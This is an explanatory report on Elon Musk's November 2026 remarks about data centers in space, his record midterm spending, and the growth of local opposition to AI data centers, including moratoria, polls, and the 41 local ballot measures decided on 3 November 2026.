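# Elon Musk's November 2026 remarks on data centers in space and the local opposition to data centers on the ground

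## What Musk said, and when

In the first week of November 2026, Elon Musk, the chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX, made two public remarks about data centers, the buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence. A little after 1 AM Eastern time on Wednesday 4 November, as US midterm election results came in, he wrote on the social network X, "Data centers in space looking pretty appealing right now". On Friday 6 November, speaking by video link to an investment conference in New York, he said, "The pitchfork level for data centers is pretty high." *If Musk Were Mad About the Election* (Pearl, 2026) embeds a copy of the post, and *Elon Musk touts data centers in space at Baron Investment Conference* (Rogers, 2026) quotes the spoken remark.

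The election was the background to both remarks. On Tuesday 3 November, Democrats won control of the House of Representatives and the Senate from President Donald Trump's Republican Party. Trump remains in office, but Democrats will control Congress from January 2027.

On the same day, voters in dozens of towns and counties sided against data centers in local ballot measures. Alongside those votes, Musk's two lines are easily read as an argument that computers should go into orbit because people won't accept data centers near them, though he doesn't say this in either line.

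### Data centers on the ground and in orbit

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies have used data centers for decades to handle email, websites and bank records. Most of the data centers now in dispute are used for AI. They hold thousands of specialized chips that train AI models or run finished models for users. These chips draw far more power than ordinary servers taking up the same space.

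The industry usually measures a data center's size by the electric power it can draw at any one moment, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW), rather than by floor area. An American home draws a little over one kilowatt on average, so a 100 MW data center running at full capacity uses about as much electricity as 80,000 homes. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

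At the New York conference, Musk spoke of reaching a "200 gigawatt per year scale", by which he meant new capacity added each year. Capacity is the rate at which a site can use energy, and is easy to confuse with the total energy used over time. A 100 MW site running at full power for a year (8,760 hours) consumes 876,000 megawatt-hours.

An orbital data center puts its chips on satellites. Solar panels supply the power, radiators give off the heat, and radio or laser links carry requests up and results down. It needs no connection to a local power grid and no building permit from a county board, so local opposition to data centers on the ground can look like a reason to build one in orbit. Very little computing is done in orbit so far. Musk told the conference that one satellite with an Nvidia chip and another with a Google chip were working in orbit, and that SpaceX's planned constellation,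 Starmind, would probably start launching in the third quarter of 2027.

Musk has a business interest in data centers both on the ground and in space. SpaceX owns xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023, which makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX also rents out capacity in ground data centers to AI rivals, including Anthropic and Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). Local opposition could therefore hurt SpaceX's business on the ground while helping it promote data centers in space.

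### The posts of 4 November

Early on Tuesday, Musk posted "Vote red today!", red being the Republican color. The post pinned to the top of his account warned that a Democratic win would mean the end of democracy. Pearl describes Musk going silent for hours that night as the returns came in, with other users remarking on it. Musk then posted the line about data centers, and about a minute later he wrote, "Guess my election-interfering space lasers didn't work this time", with a shrugging emoji. He also deleted "Vote red today!". By about 3:15 AM he was posting about his companies' products again.

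News reports disagree on the order of the two posts, and several trim the joke. Open Magazine's *'My Space Lasers Didn't Work'* (2026) puts the laser post first and then introduces the one about data centers as "a separate post". The news agency report edited by Mishra (2026), *Guess my space lasers didn't work*, has the order right, but its headline omits "election-interfering", which the joke depends on. Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, quotes only the laser post as Musk's response to the results.

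The posts' identifying numbers show which came first, because X builds the time of posting into each number. Dividing the number by 2^22 (4,194,304) and dropping the remainder gives the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. The numbers in the two links in Pearl's article work out to 1:12:13 and 1:13:26 AM Eastern time, so the post about data centers came first, by 73 seconds. *Musk Says "Data Centers In Space Looking Pretty Appealing Right Now"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) relays a consistent time from the technology site 404 Media, "a little after 1 AM".

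Musk broke his silence with the line about data centers, which does not mention the election, and then made a joke about lasers and the election. The order affects the meaning a little, because if the lasers had come first, the data centers would read as the second half of an election joke.

The post is nine words long. It mentions no ballot measure, candidate, party or place, and the only hint of a cause is "right now". Reporters interpreted it differently. Pearl took it as a wisecrack, "presumably" about government becoming less friendly to data center construction. Open Magazine tied it to the shift of power in Washington. Tiarsmith called the post "cryptic", but the headline placed it directly after the local votes against data centers. In France, the headline of Lausson (2026), *Dégouté par le résultat des midterms malgré tout l'argent versé*, described Musk as disgusted by the midterm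 results and thinking of withdrawing his data centers into space.

The election very likely had something to do with the post, given the hour and a joke about the election 73 seconds later. Musk could have been thinking of the new Congress, the defeats in Texas (where most of his companies have their headquarters), the local ballot measures, or some combination of them. He could also have been promoting something SpaceX hopes to sell while many people were looking at his account. The post fits all of these explanations, so it is not evidence that the local votes in particular changed his mind.

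### The "pitchfork" line

The second remark refers more directly to public hostility. The phrase "pitchfork level" alludes to the angry villagers who carry pitchforks in old films, and it implies that public anger can be measured.

Musk made the remarks at the start of an hour-long conversation with Ron Baron, who heads the investment firm Baron Capital, at the firm's annual conference in the Metropolitan Opera House. The audience was friendly. The conference brings together the firm's shareholders, financial professionals and the heads of companies it invests in, according to Baron Capital's *33rd Annual Baron Investment Conference*.

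Musk spoke on Friday 6 November. Baron Capital scheduled the conference for that day, starting at 8 AM, and Rogers published an account of the conversation at 11:16 that morning. *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers* (Liang, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, wrongly dates the talk to 7 November, "local US time". It was already past midnight in Taipei when Rogers's account appeared, which may explain the error.

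Musk's "pitchfork" line is about data centers in general and does not mention space. Baron raised data centers in space later in the hour, and the answers Rogers quotes are about electricity supply, the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere and launch costs, not angry neighbors. The sentence connecting the two subjects, which calls space "an obvious solution to the data center dilemma", is Rogers's, not Musk's. Rogers also notes that Musk was not asked about the midterm result.

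Within the same hour at the conference, Musk commented on opposition to data centers and argued for putting them in orbit, without explicitly linking the two. This is closer than the X post to the argument that local opposition is a reason to build in orbit, but Musk did not say that it was his reason.

### What Musk spent on the election

Almost every report of the X post also mentioned money, since Musk was the largest donor of the election and most of the money went to the losing side. The best figure is $486 million. It comes from a Bloomberg count, quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026), of what he gave to candidates and committees. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, so long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.)

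The lowest of the other published figures is less than half of that. Most of the difference comes from what each figure includes and its cutoff date. ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026), a wire story of 12 October, covered only his donations since July. Buchanan (2026), in *Humiliated Musk Scrubs Posts After Burning $500M on Midterms*, gave one figure for Texas and another for the whole country. Novaknown's *Musk Lost a $458m Bet on the Congress* (2026) repeated a Forbes count.

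| Figure | What it counts | Date of the count | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $200 million | The Texas Senate race | Election week | Mesa |
| About $224 million | Texas only, a New York Times estimate | 2 November | Buchanan |
| About $250 million | Republican campaigns for Congress, according to NBC News | Election night | Open Magazine |
| More than $276 million | Giving since July | 12 October | ABC News |
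| $445.6 million | All giving found in federal filings, including money from a nonprofit he controls | Gifts through 14 October | Mesa |
| At least $458 million | Spending to keep Congress Republican, according to Forbes | 4 November | Novaknown |
| About $474 million | Contributions in the Federal Election Commission's database | 4 November | Buchanan |
| $486 million | Gifts to candidates and committees, according to Bloomberg | 3 December | Political Wire |

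The $445.6 million and $474 million figures are based directly on filings with the Federal Election Commission, the agency that collects campaign finance reports. The $486 million figure very probably is too. Committees' last regular reports before the election covered the period through 14 October, and the next were due on 3 December, the day the Bloomberg figure came out.

The reported sums are also consistent. Bloomberg put Musk's giving in the final days at $41 million, which brings the $445.6 million to $486.6 million. The counts of $458 million and $474 million, from the days around the vote, fall in between, presumably because only some of the late gifts had become public by then. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk spent nearly $500 million on the midterms and lost big* and the other outlets that reported "half a billion" rounded up the same total.

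Even $486 million may be too low. Mesa points out that the filings don't include money given to groups that do not report to the commission. NBC's figure of $250 million covers campaigns for Congress rather than his total spending. Mishra repeats the figure as the amount Musk spent supporting Republican candidates.

By any national total from election week, this was far more than the roughly $291 million Musk spent in 2024, when he helped Trump return to the presidency. It also went against what he said in May 2025, after a costly defeat in a Wisconsin court election. He said then that he would do "a lot less" political spending, though he did not rule out spending more if he saw a reason.

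Musk's election spending makes the X post weaker evidence of his views on data centers. He had just put $486 million into an election in which his side lost both chambers, so he had reason to joke about leaving the planet whatever he thought of county zoning boards. Two weeks later he distanced himself somewhat from the party he had funded. "I'm not MAGA," he said in an interview at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, adding that he saw "positives and negatives in both parties" (Ecarma, 2026, *Musk: "I'm not MAGA"*).

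## How local opposition stops or delays a data center

A large data center needs approval from several public bodies before it can operate. Residents can rarely veto a project themselves, but they can press each body to refuse or delay approval. Delays are expensive for a developer who has promised a customer capacity by a certain date. The order of approvals differs from state to state, and developers usually seek several at once.

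### The approvals a project needs

The developer starts by buying land or an option on it, often under nondisclosure agreements that keep local officials from discussing the plan. Only the seller can refuse at this point, but the secrecy can cause trouble later. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks local opposition. Its *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists the agreements among the reasons people are calling for more disclosure. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Amazon and Google have begun to drop the agreements.

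Next, the city council or county board generally has to rezone farmland or residential land before it can hold an industrial building, and local officials usually have to approve the site plan as well. In some places residents can then try to overturn the rezoning by referendum. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents needed 15,611 valid signatures to challenge the rezoning of 838 acres and collected 21,029, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures against a 600-acre campus because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the properties, and two lawsuits followed.

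Many developers also ask for tax breaks, which a state may offer to all data centers or a city may grant to one project. The law firm Troutman (2026) counted 38 states with such incentives in May, 28 of which were considering bills to end or reduce them. Virginia exempts qualifying operators from sales tax on computers and software. Refusing a tax break may send the developer elsewhere, though it doesn't prohibit the data center. Opponents in Independence, Missouri, petitioned for a public vote on one incentive ordinance, but a judge ruled in March that it was not subject to a referendum.

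The local utility has to connect the site to the grid, which can require new substations and transmission lines, and state regulators typically approve the rates it charges. Some states now use large-load tariffs, special rates that make big power users pay for the grid construction they require (Krawczyk, 2026, *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*). In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects waiting for a grid connection. The audit is adding months of delay, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). Georgia voters elect their utility regulators, and in November 2025 they replaced two Republican incumbents with Democrats, one of whom had complained of "sweetheart deals" for big tech companies (Goldman, 2025, *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*).

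State environmental agencies issue the air permits required for on-site gas turbines and backup generators, and the permits for discharging cooling water. Freezing these permits can delay a project even after it has won every local vote. Texas froze its environmental agency's permits for data centers on 21 September. On 9 October, Oregon froze air and water-discharge permits until July 2027.

Voters can also remove the officials who approve a project. In April 2026, residents of Festus, Missouri, voted out every incumbent on the city council, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data center, Krawczyk reports. An approval generally outlasts the officials who voted for it, so such a defeat is mainly a warning to other councils. The same week in Indianapolis, someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of a council member who supported a data center and left a note reading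 "No Data Centers".

A moratorium stops data center applications at the outset. According to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026), most local moratoriums are temporary pauses while officials write standards. Not every local government has the power to adopt one. Fitzgerald reported for the news service Stateline that commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action and told them they lacked the authority. South Dakota, by contrast, passed a law that stops the state from limiting local power to regulate or ban data centers.

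A local vote against a data center may not stop it. Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion project, and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune (2026).

### A 50 MW project in Monterey Park

In Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 people near downtown Los Angeles, opponents stopped a project at the land-use step. The investment firm HMC StratCap wanted to convert a site on Saturn Avenue into a data center drawing about 50 MW at its peak, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. That is small for an AI data center, but Governing's *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers* reports that it would have used three times as much electricity as all of Monterey Park and stood less than 500 feet from the nearest home.

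The developer expected to pay the city about $5 million a year in tax. Stimson's *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban* also mentions support from some union workers and the prospect of an anchor tenant for a largely vacant business park. But public opposition grew through 2024 and 2025, and the city council came to oppose the project unanimously. On 4 March 2026, the council voted to put a permanent ban on the June ballot. HMC StratCap withdrew its plan that month and said it would stay out of the ballot campaign.

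The ban, Measure NDC, passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, or 88% to 12%. The widely reported 86% was an early count. The council had already banned data centers by ordinance, but a later council could have repealed that ordinance. Only another public vote can undo the measure. By June there was no project left to stop, so the vote was about preventing future ones.

### From local votes to state moratoria

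Monterey Park appears to have been the first US city to ban data centers by public vote, but voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had passed a related measure in April, by 2,710 votes to 1,371. It requires voter approval before the city creates a tax incremental district worth or costing more than about $10 million. (In such a district, the extra property tax from new development helps pay for the development's costs.) The measure doesn't ban data centers, and it applies to other large projects too. It came too late to affect the $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle that prompted it.

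Maine's legislature went further and passed a moratorium until November 2027 on data centers of 20 MW or more. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it that spring. In her veto message she agreed that a moratorium would be "appropriate", given the effects of massive data centers in other states, but objected that the bill would block a project with strong local support on the site of a closed paper mill. The town had lost hundreds of jobs when the mill closed. According to MultiState, nobody spoke for or against the data center when local authorities voted on it, and they approved it unanimously.

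The Maine bill would have affected little capacity, under 5 MW by SemiAnalysis' estimate, according to a Chinese summary of its research, Huxiu's *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026). New York, a much larger state, imposed the first statewide moratorium on 14 July through an executive order by Governor Kathy Hochul, which did not need a vote in the legislature. The order pauses environmental permits for up to a year for data centers of 50 MW or more, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). Meanwhile, state officials are preparing a general environmental impact statement that will set common standards for later projects.

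Local moratoria were spreading quickly. At the end of June, Chang (2026) reported in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that local governments had adopted more than 300 bans and moratoria since 2023, the vast majority of them in 2026. Davis and Olson chart a survey by Michael Bommarito that found 173 new moratoria in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025. Davis and Olson still gave the total as "more than 300" at the end of October, four months after Chang's report, so that figure is probably well out of date.

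Some of these governments had no specific project to oppose. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium in August after developers approached neighboring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that runs through 2031, citing its limited water supply. These moratoriums don't delay any project at first, but they reduce the sites available to later developers. In November, the side that wanted limits won 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

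### What people object to

National polls found opposition growing over the same months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July about building new data centers in their area. It found that 61% were somewhat or strongly opposed, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Most Democrats and most Republicans were opposed.

In an earlier and larger survey, Pew Research Center asked 8,512 adults what they thought data centers were good and bad for. The survey ran from 20 to 26 January, and its results appear in *How Americans view data centers' impact in various areas* (2026).

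| Effect on | Mostly bad | Mostly good | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% | 17% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% | 21% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% | 22% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 25% | 17% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 23% | 27% |

The remaining respondents said "neither", gave no answer or had not heard of data centers. No answer reached 40%, so in January many people had not yet formed a view. More people saw data centers as good than as bad for jobs and tax revenue, the two topics the industry talks about most.

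The worry about electricity bills is plausible, because data centers can raise them in two ways. A utility may build lines and substations for data centers and spread the cost over all its customers. "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility," one resident complained in a local dispute that Fortune (2026) covered in June. New demand can also raise the price of power where supply doesn't keep up. In November 2025 Goldman noted that electricity rates had risen in states where companies planned major new facilities. Rates can rise for other reasons, so this doesn't show how much of the increase came from data centers.

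In response, several big technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a "ratepayer protection pledge" at the White House to pay for their own power and grid connections, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. Keeping the pledge would largely address the complaint about substations. It would do less about the price of power, because a company that pays in full for its electricity still competes with everyone else for it, unless it also adds new power plants. The pledge is voluntary, and in a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy group, only 15% of voters thought that was sufficient.

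Google's data centers used about 7.7 billion gallons of water worldwide in 2024, according to *Local Opposition Blocks $68 Billion in US AI Data Centers* (Mills, 2026). That is 21 million gallons a day, or about as much as 70,000 American households use at 300 gallons each. It is not a great deal spread over the world, but a single large site in a dry county could be a serious problem. Mills adds that a significant share of Google's water came from areas where it was already fairly scarce.

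Developers point to closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water instead of evaporating it. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports critics' response that even efficient systems can strain local supplies at the scale of a large AI campus. Barkin and colleagues say the effect depends on the cooling design and the local supply, which is a good reason to require a water study for each site. When the Rainey Center told voters that modern data centers reuse water for up to a decade, support rose by a net 31 points. This shows that the recycling argument persuades people, but it doesn't show how much water a particular site would use.

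Noise is harder to judge from national figures because the amount that reaches nearby homes depends on a data center's distance and design. It comes mainly from cooling equipment and generators. Stimson reports that supporters of data centers call the concern overstated. They may be right about many sites, but a building 500 feet from a house is more likely to disturb residents than one in the middle of an industrial park. Local governments can reduce much of this with noise limits and minimum distances from homes, and some have used moratoria to gain time to write such rules.

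Opponents complain that data centers take up farms and open space and drive up land prices. Mills reports that a lobbyist for Virginia home builders told a hearing in January that data centers were outbidding housing developers across much of Northern Virginia. Mills also writes that land in some Texas markets had gone from $40,000 to $300,000 an acre. Home builders have an interest in cheap land, and the landowners who sell at those prices presumably don't object. Reusing a vacant site, such as the paper mill in Maine, avoids most of the problem.

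The industry's most reliable job figures are for construction, which can employ hundreds of people but ends when the building is finished. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said in a statement that Monterey Park's ban would deprive the area of "high-wage jobs" and tax revenue, but it did not say how many jobs. The tax revenue, at $5 million a year, comes to about $83 for each resident of Monterey Park. The total is significant for a city budget, but residents who expected higher bills and noise could reasonably turn it down.

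### How much building the opposition stops

Data Center Watch publishes the most widely quoted counts of affected projects. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered about two years. The group has since published quarterly figures, including those in *Q1 2026*.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
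| Two years before the first report | not given | $64 billion ($18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed) | 142 |
| All of 2025 | at least 48 | $156 billion | 396 at year's end |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The 45 projects made up more than half of the large developments that the group began tracking in the second quarter, according to TechSpot. The fall in that quarter therefore doesn't necessarily mean that opposition weakened.

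These figures combine projects delayed by a few months with projects that will never be built, and the dollar values are what developers announced, not what they had spent. One very large project can also account for most of the total. Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which Oracle is involved in, has an announced cost of $165 billion, more than Data Center Watch's figure for all of 2025. According to Huxiu's summary, its expected opening has slipped from 2026 to 2029 because of trouble with approvals. Davis and Olson list local opposition, permits and power supply as causes of the delays, and it would be hard to say how much of the lost time each caused.

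Developers canceled at least 25 data center projects in 2025 after local opposition, up from six in 2024, according to a count by the research service Heatmap Pro cited in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Together, the projects canceled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 GW. Nearly 100 projects faced some opposition that year, according to Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*, or roughly four for every cancellation. There were more than 20 further cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's May report.

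SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the industry, argues that moratoria in particular have had little effect. In September it estimated that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW planned in places with local restrictions faced a delay. By mid-October its estimate was 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The firm checked projects one by one and found that most already had legal protection or would not need the affected permit until after the moratorium expired.

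SemiAnalysis's finding is compatible with the higher counts from Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro. SemiAnalysis measured the effect of moratoria, and a developer who gives up during a zoning fight, as HMC StratCap did, may never face one. Its October estimate also left out the Texas permit freeze, which would be a large omission in an estimate of how much all government restrictions are holding up.

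Sources also disagree about how common delays are overall. In February the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the world's data centers due in 2026 could be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). In June Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) rejected the version of this claim that had spread about the United States, in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. According to Huxiu's summary, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast by only 1% over the previous six months for the capacity that the largest companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026.

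The building boom is continuing. Barkin and colleagues expect 33.8 GW of new capacity in their top 20 states in 2027 and say about three-quarters of it is already under construction. (Davis and Olson write that the US may add more than 50 GW that year, but SemiAnalysis gives that figure for the whole world.) By comparison, the 4.7 GW that developers canceled in 2025 is noticeable but not enough to stop the boom, and some of those developers may have built elsewhere. An analyst at the property firm Cushman & Wakefield said in June that local pushback was slowing the market and making some developers rethink their sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* (2026).

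Opponents have a better chance of affecting the capacity added in 2028. SemiAnalysis forecasts 62.2 GW of US additions that year, and most of those projects have not started construction, so many still need approvals that a state or county could withhold. Texas accounts for close to 30% of the total. Barkin and colleagues call a prolonged permit freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast, much bigger than anything a single town could do.

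## How towns and counties voted on 3 November 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers on 3 November, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to Bonatesta's count for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures.

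| Type of measure | Number | Result | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial ban | 12 | Approved | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved | Maine |
| Zoning rules for land outside towns | 2 | Approved | Adams County, Ohio |
| Voter approval of large projects | 2 | Approved | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
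| Financial guarantee from developers | 1 | Approved | Perry, Ohio |
| Advisory, against data centers | 2 | Approved | Illinois |
| Advisory, for data centers | 7 | Defeated | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rezoning for industry | 4 | Defeated | Wilmington, Ohio |
| Data centers as a permitted land use | 1 | Defeated | Boulder City, Nevada |
| Terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Defeated | Ashville, Ohio |
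| Extra review of large projects | 1 | Defeated | Harwood, North Dakota |

Nine of the 40 wins were on advisory measures, which are not binding. The other 31 included 17 bans, though most of these still allow smaller data centers or make narrow exceptions. Three were moratoriums that expire after six months. Five measures add a condition without prohibiting anything. In Perry, for example, a developer of a very large data center who wants certain tax incentives must now give the community financial guarantees. In the remaining six, voters rejected proposals that would have helped a project, which left the existing rules in place.

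News reports sometimes fail to distinguish advisory measures from binding ones, or partial bans from full ones. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, writes that Illinois communities backed a moratorium and restrictions. However, all seven Illinois measures were advisory. Trapnell also lists Granville and Piqua, in Ohio, among the outright bans. The stock newsletter AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026) lists both as 25 MW caps, which is consistent with Ballotpedia's count of three full and eight partial bans in Ohio.

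The side that wanted limits lost only in Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. Its measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve a large industrial project. Voters rejected it 325 to 105. According to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026), the measure would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital already had approval to build there, and the mayor, who opposed the measure, disputed that the vote was simply a referendum on data centers. The residents who proposed the measure blamed a campaign against it for the defeat, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026). The result is therefore weak evidence that Harwood's residents want more data centers.

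### A 25 MW cap in Trenton, Ohio

Trenton, a small city in southwest Ohio, voted by about 80% to 20% to amend its charter to prohibit data centers that draw more than 25 MW, half the size of the project that Monterey Park's residents stopped. A proposed amendment to the Ohio constitution has the same threshold, and the eight cities and villages with caps may have taken it from there.

In August, the Trenton city council rejected a residents' group's ballot petition to ban data centers because it had only 300-odd valid signatures, fewer than the city charter required, as Nissley (2026) reported in *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* The measure still reached the November ballot.

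Trenton's ban on data centers above 25 MW affects two projects differently. One is a data center that the property company Prologis was already building in the city, with permits. By ten days after the election, Prologis had filed a federal lawsuit arguing that the ban is unconstitutional and that it cannot apply to an already permitted project, according to Nissley (2026), in *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban*. American courts often protect developers from later rule changes if they have a valid permit and have begun building, so the second argument may be easier to win. Winning on that argument alone would save this project but leave the ban in force for others. If Prologis loses, it could still operate a data center of 25 MW or less on the site.

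Some residents doubt that the city, which is the defendant, will defend the ban vigorously. On 19 November they asked to join the case, arguing that Trenton and Prologis "actually share a common goal", as Nissley (2026) reported in *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban*. They have some reason to worry, since the council rejected their petition in August.

The other project is Amazon's. The vote blocks Trenton's plan to annex 600 acres for it, according to *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026). But the land is outside the city limits, where the cap doesn't apply, so Amazon can still try to build there if the township and county allow it. That may be getting harder. On 7 December the trustees of St. Clair Township, in the same county, moved to ban data centers, "possibly stopping" a large Amazon development, according to *St. Clair Township trustees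 vote to ban data centers* (Barrier, 2026).

Voters in Oregon, a city near Toledo, approved the same kind of cap with 60.7% of the vote, the narrowest result among the eight caps. Within two days, Vantage Data Centers announced that its proposal there would "not move forward as proposed". Vantage's project was still a proposal, whereas Prologis already had buildings under construction.

### Approval rules in Grove City and negotiating terms in Ashville

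Issue 28 in Grove City, a suburb of Columbus, requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day, but it does not ban any development. The water limit is roughly the daily use of 1,700 households. A 30 MW data center on 10 acres would need a vote even if it used hardly any water, and so would a 60-acre warehouse. The measure also sets community-impact standards that the city can enforce.

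A developer in Grove City can either stay under all three limits, which most AI data centers would exceed, or ask the voters for permission. A company could win such a vote by offering enough in return, such as lower taxes or a new water plant. It would still have to pay for a campaign and wait for an election, and voters could reject the project after months of design work. Many developers would probably try another suburb first.

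Ashville voted on a narrower question: whether to uphold Resolution 06-2026, which the village had adopted as a summary of terms to guide its negotiations with the data center company EdgeConneX. Voters rejected it. The vote removes the village's negotiating outline but does not ban data centers or change any zoning. EdgeConneX can propose different terms for the village to consider, though opponents could petition against a new resolution too. The company could also apply for permits without an agreement where existing zoning allows, or move to land outside the village.

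A council can sometimes avoid a referendum by repealing the contested ordinance and then passing it again. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against an ordinance regulating data centers, which they considered too weak. In March, the council voted 4 to 2 to repeal it instead of holding a referendum. According to Ballotpedia, the mayor explained that the council could "turn around and re-enact it at the next meeting", whereas waiting for a public vote would have suspended the ordinance for five months.

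### Why the published counts differ

Outside the Beltway's *A Bad Day for Elon Musk and Super Intelligence* (2026), published the morning after the election, quoted a Washington Post story reporting that voters in "at least 29 jurisdictions" had passed bans or restrictions. The Post counted places, while Ballotpedia counted contests, four of which were in Wilmington. EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026) put the 41 measures in 38 jurisdictions, so the side that wanted limits won in 37 places, every jurisdiction except Harwood.

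Most of the remaining gap probably arises because the Post referred to measures that voters "passed". Taken literally, this excludes places such as Boulder City, where voters defeated a measure that favored data centers. But Ballotpedia lists only 27 approved measures, so the Post must have counted at least two places on some other basis. It may have treated a rejected rezoning as a restriction. Its figure was also early, as the words "at least" suggest.

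In a third count, the polling firm Redbud Consulting's tracker had 33 restrictive measures passed or leading late on election night, according to Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026). Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes a measure only if the question itself is about data centers, and counts a "no" to a data center as a vote to restrict. Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) reports that Fortune counted 45 measures and also found Harwood to be the only exception. Ballotpedia's figure is the best to use because anyone can check its breakdown.

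### How much the 40 wins show

Most of these votes took place where opposition was organized, so the score of 40 to 1 is not evidence of nearly unanimous opposition across the country. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reports that in September Ballotpedia knew of 38 measures for the whole year. Residents had put 31 of them on the ballot by petition, which takes people who already care enough to knock on doors, and local governments had referred the other seven.

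Opponents of data centers forced votes even on some measures that Ballotpedia counts as favorable to data centers, such as four in Wilmington. The city had rezoned four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center, and opponents collected signatures to overturn the decision. Voters then decided whether the rezoning should stand.

The 40 wins can't be used to estimate what share of American towns would accept a data center, because a place that wants one rarely has a reason to hold a vote. Its council can approve the project, as Harwood's did in September 2025 when it rezoned 320 acres for Applied Digital. If few residents object, nobody petitions for a vote and the place isn't counted. Places where opponents gather too few signatures aren't counted either. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents submitted about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed.

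When opponents forced a vote, they mostly won by wide margins, with 82% in Granville, 80% in Trenton and more than 75% in Hubbard. A win wasn't guaranteed, because a few hundred signatures can put a measure on a small city's ballot without showing how thousands of other residents will vote. But the results fit the national polls and an October poll by Bowling Green State University, cited by Trapnell, in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Developers who face a referendum will therefore probably lose.

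Most of the places with known figures are small. Opponents in Wilmington needed 1,122 signatures, or 35% of the votes cast there in the last election for governor, so about 3,200 people voted in that election. Grove City had about 41,000 residents in the 2020 census, and Janesville had about 66,000. Even if the 38 places averaged 30,000 people, their combined population would be about 1.1 million, or about 0.3% of the US population. Small places can still matter a good deal to the industry because they have much of the cheap land.

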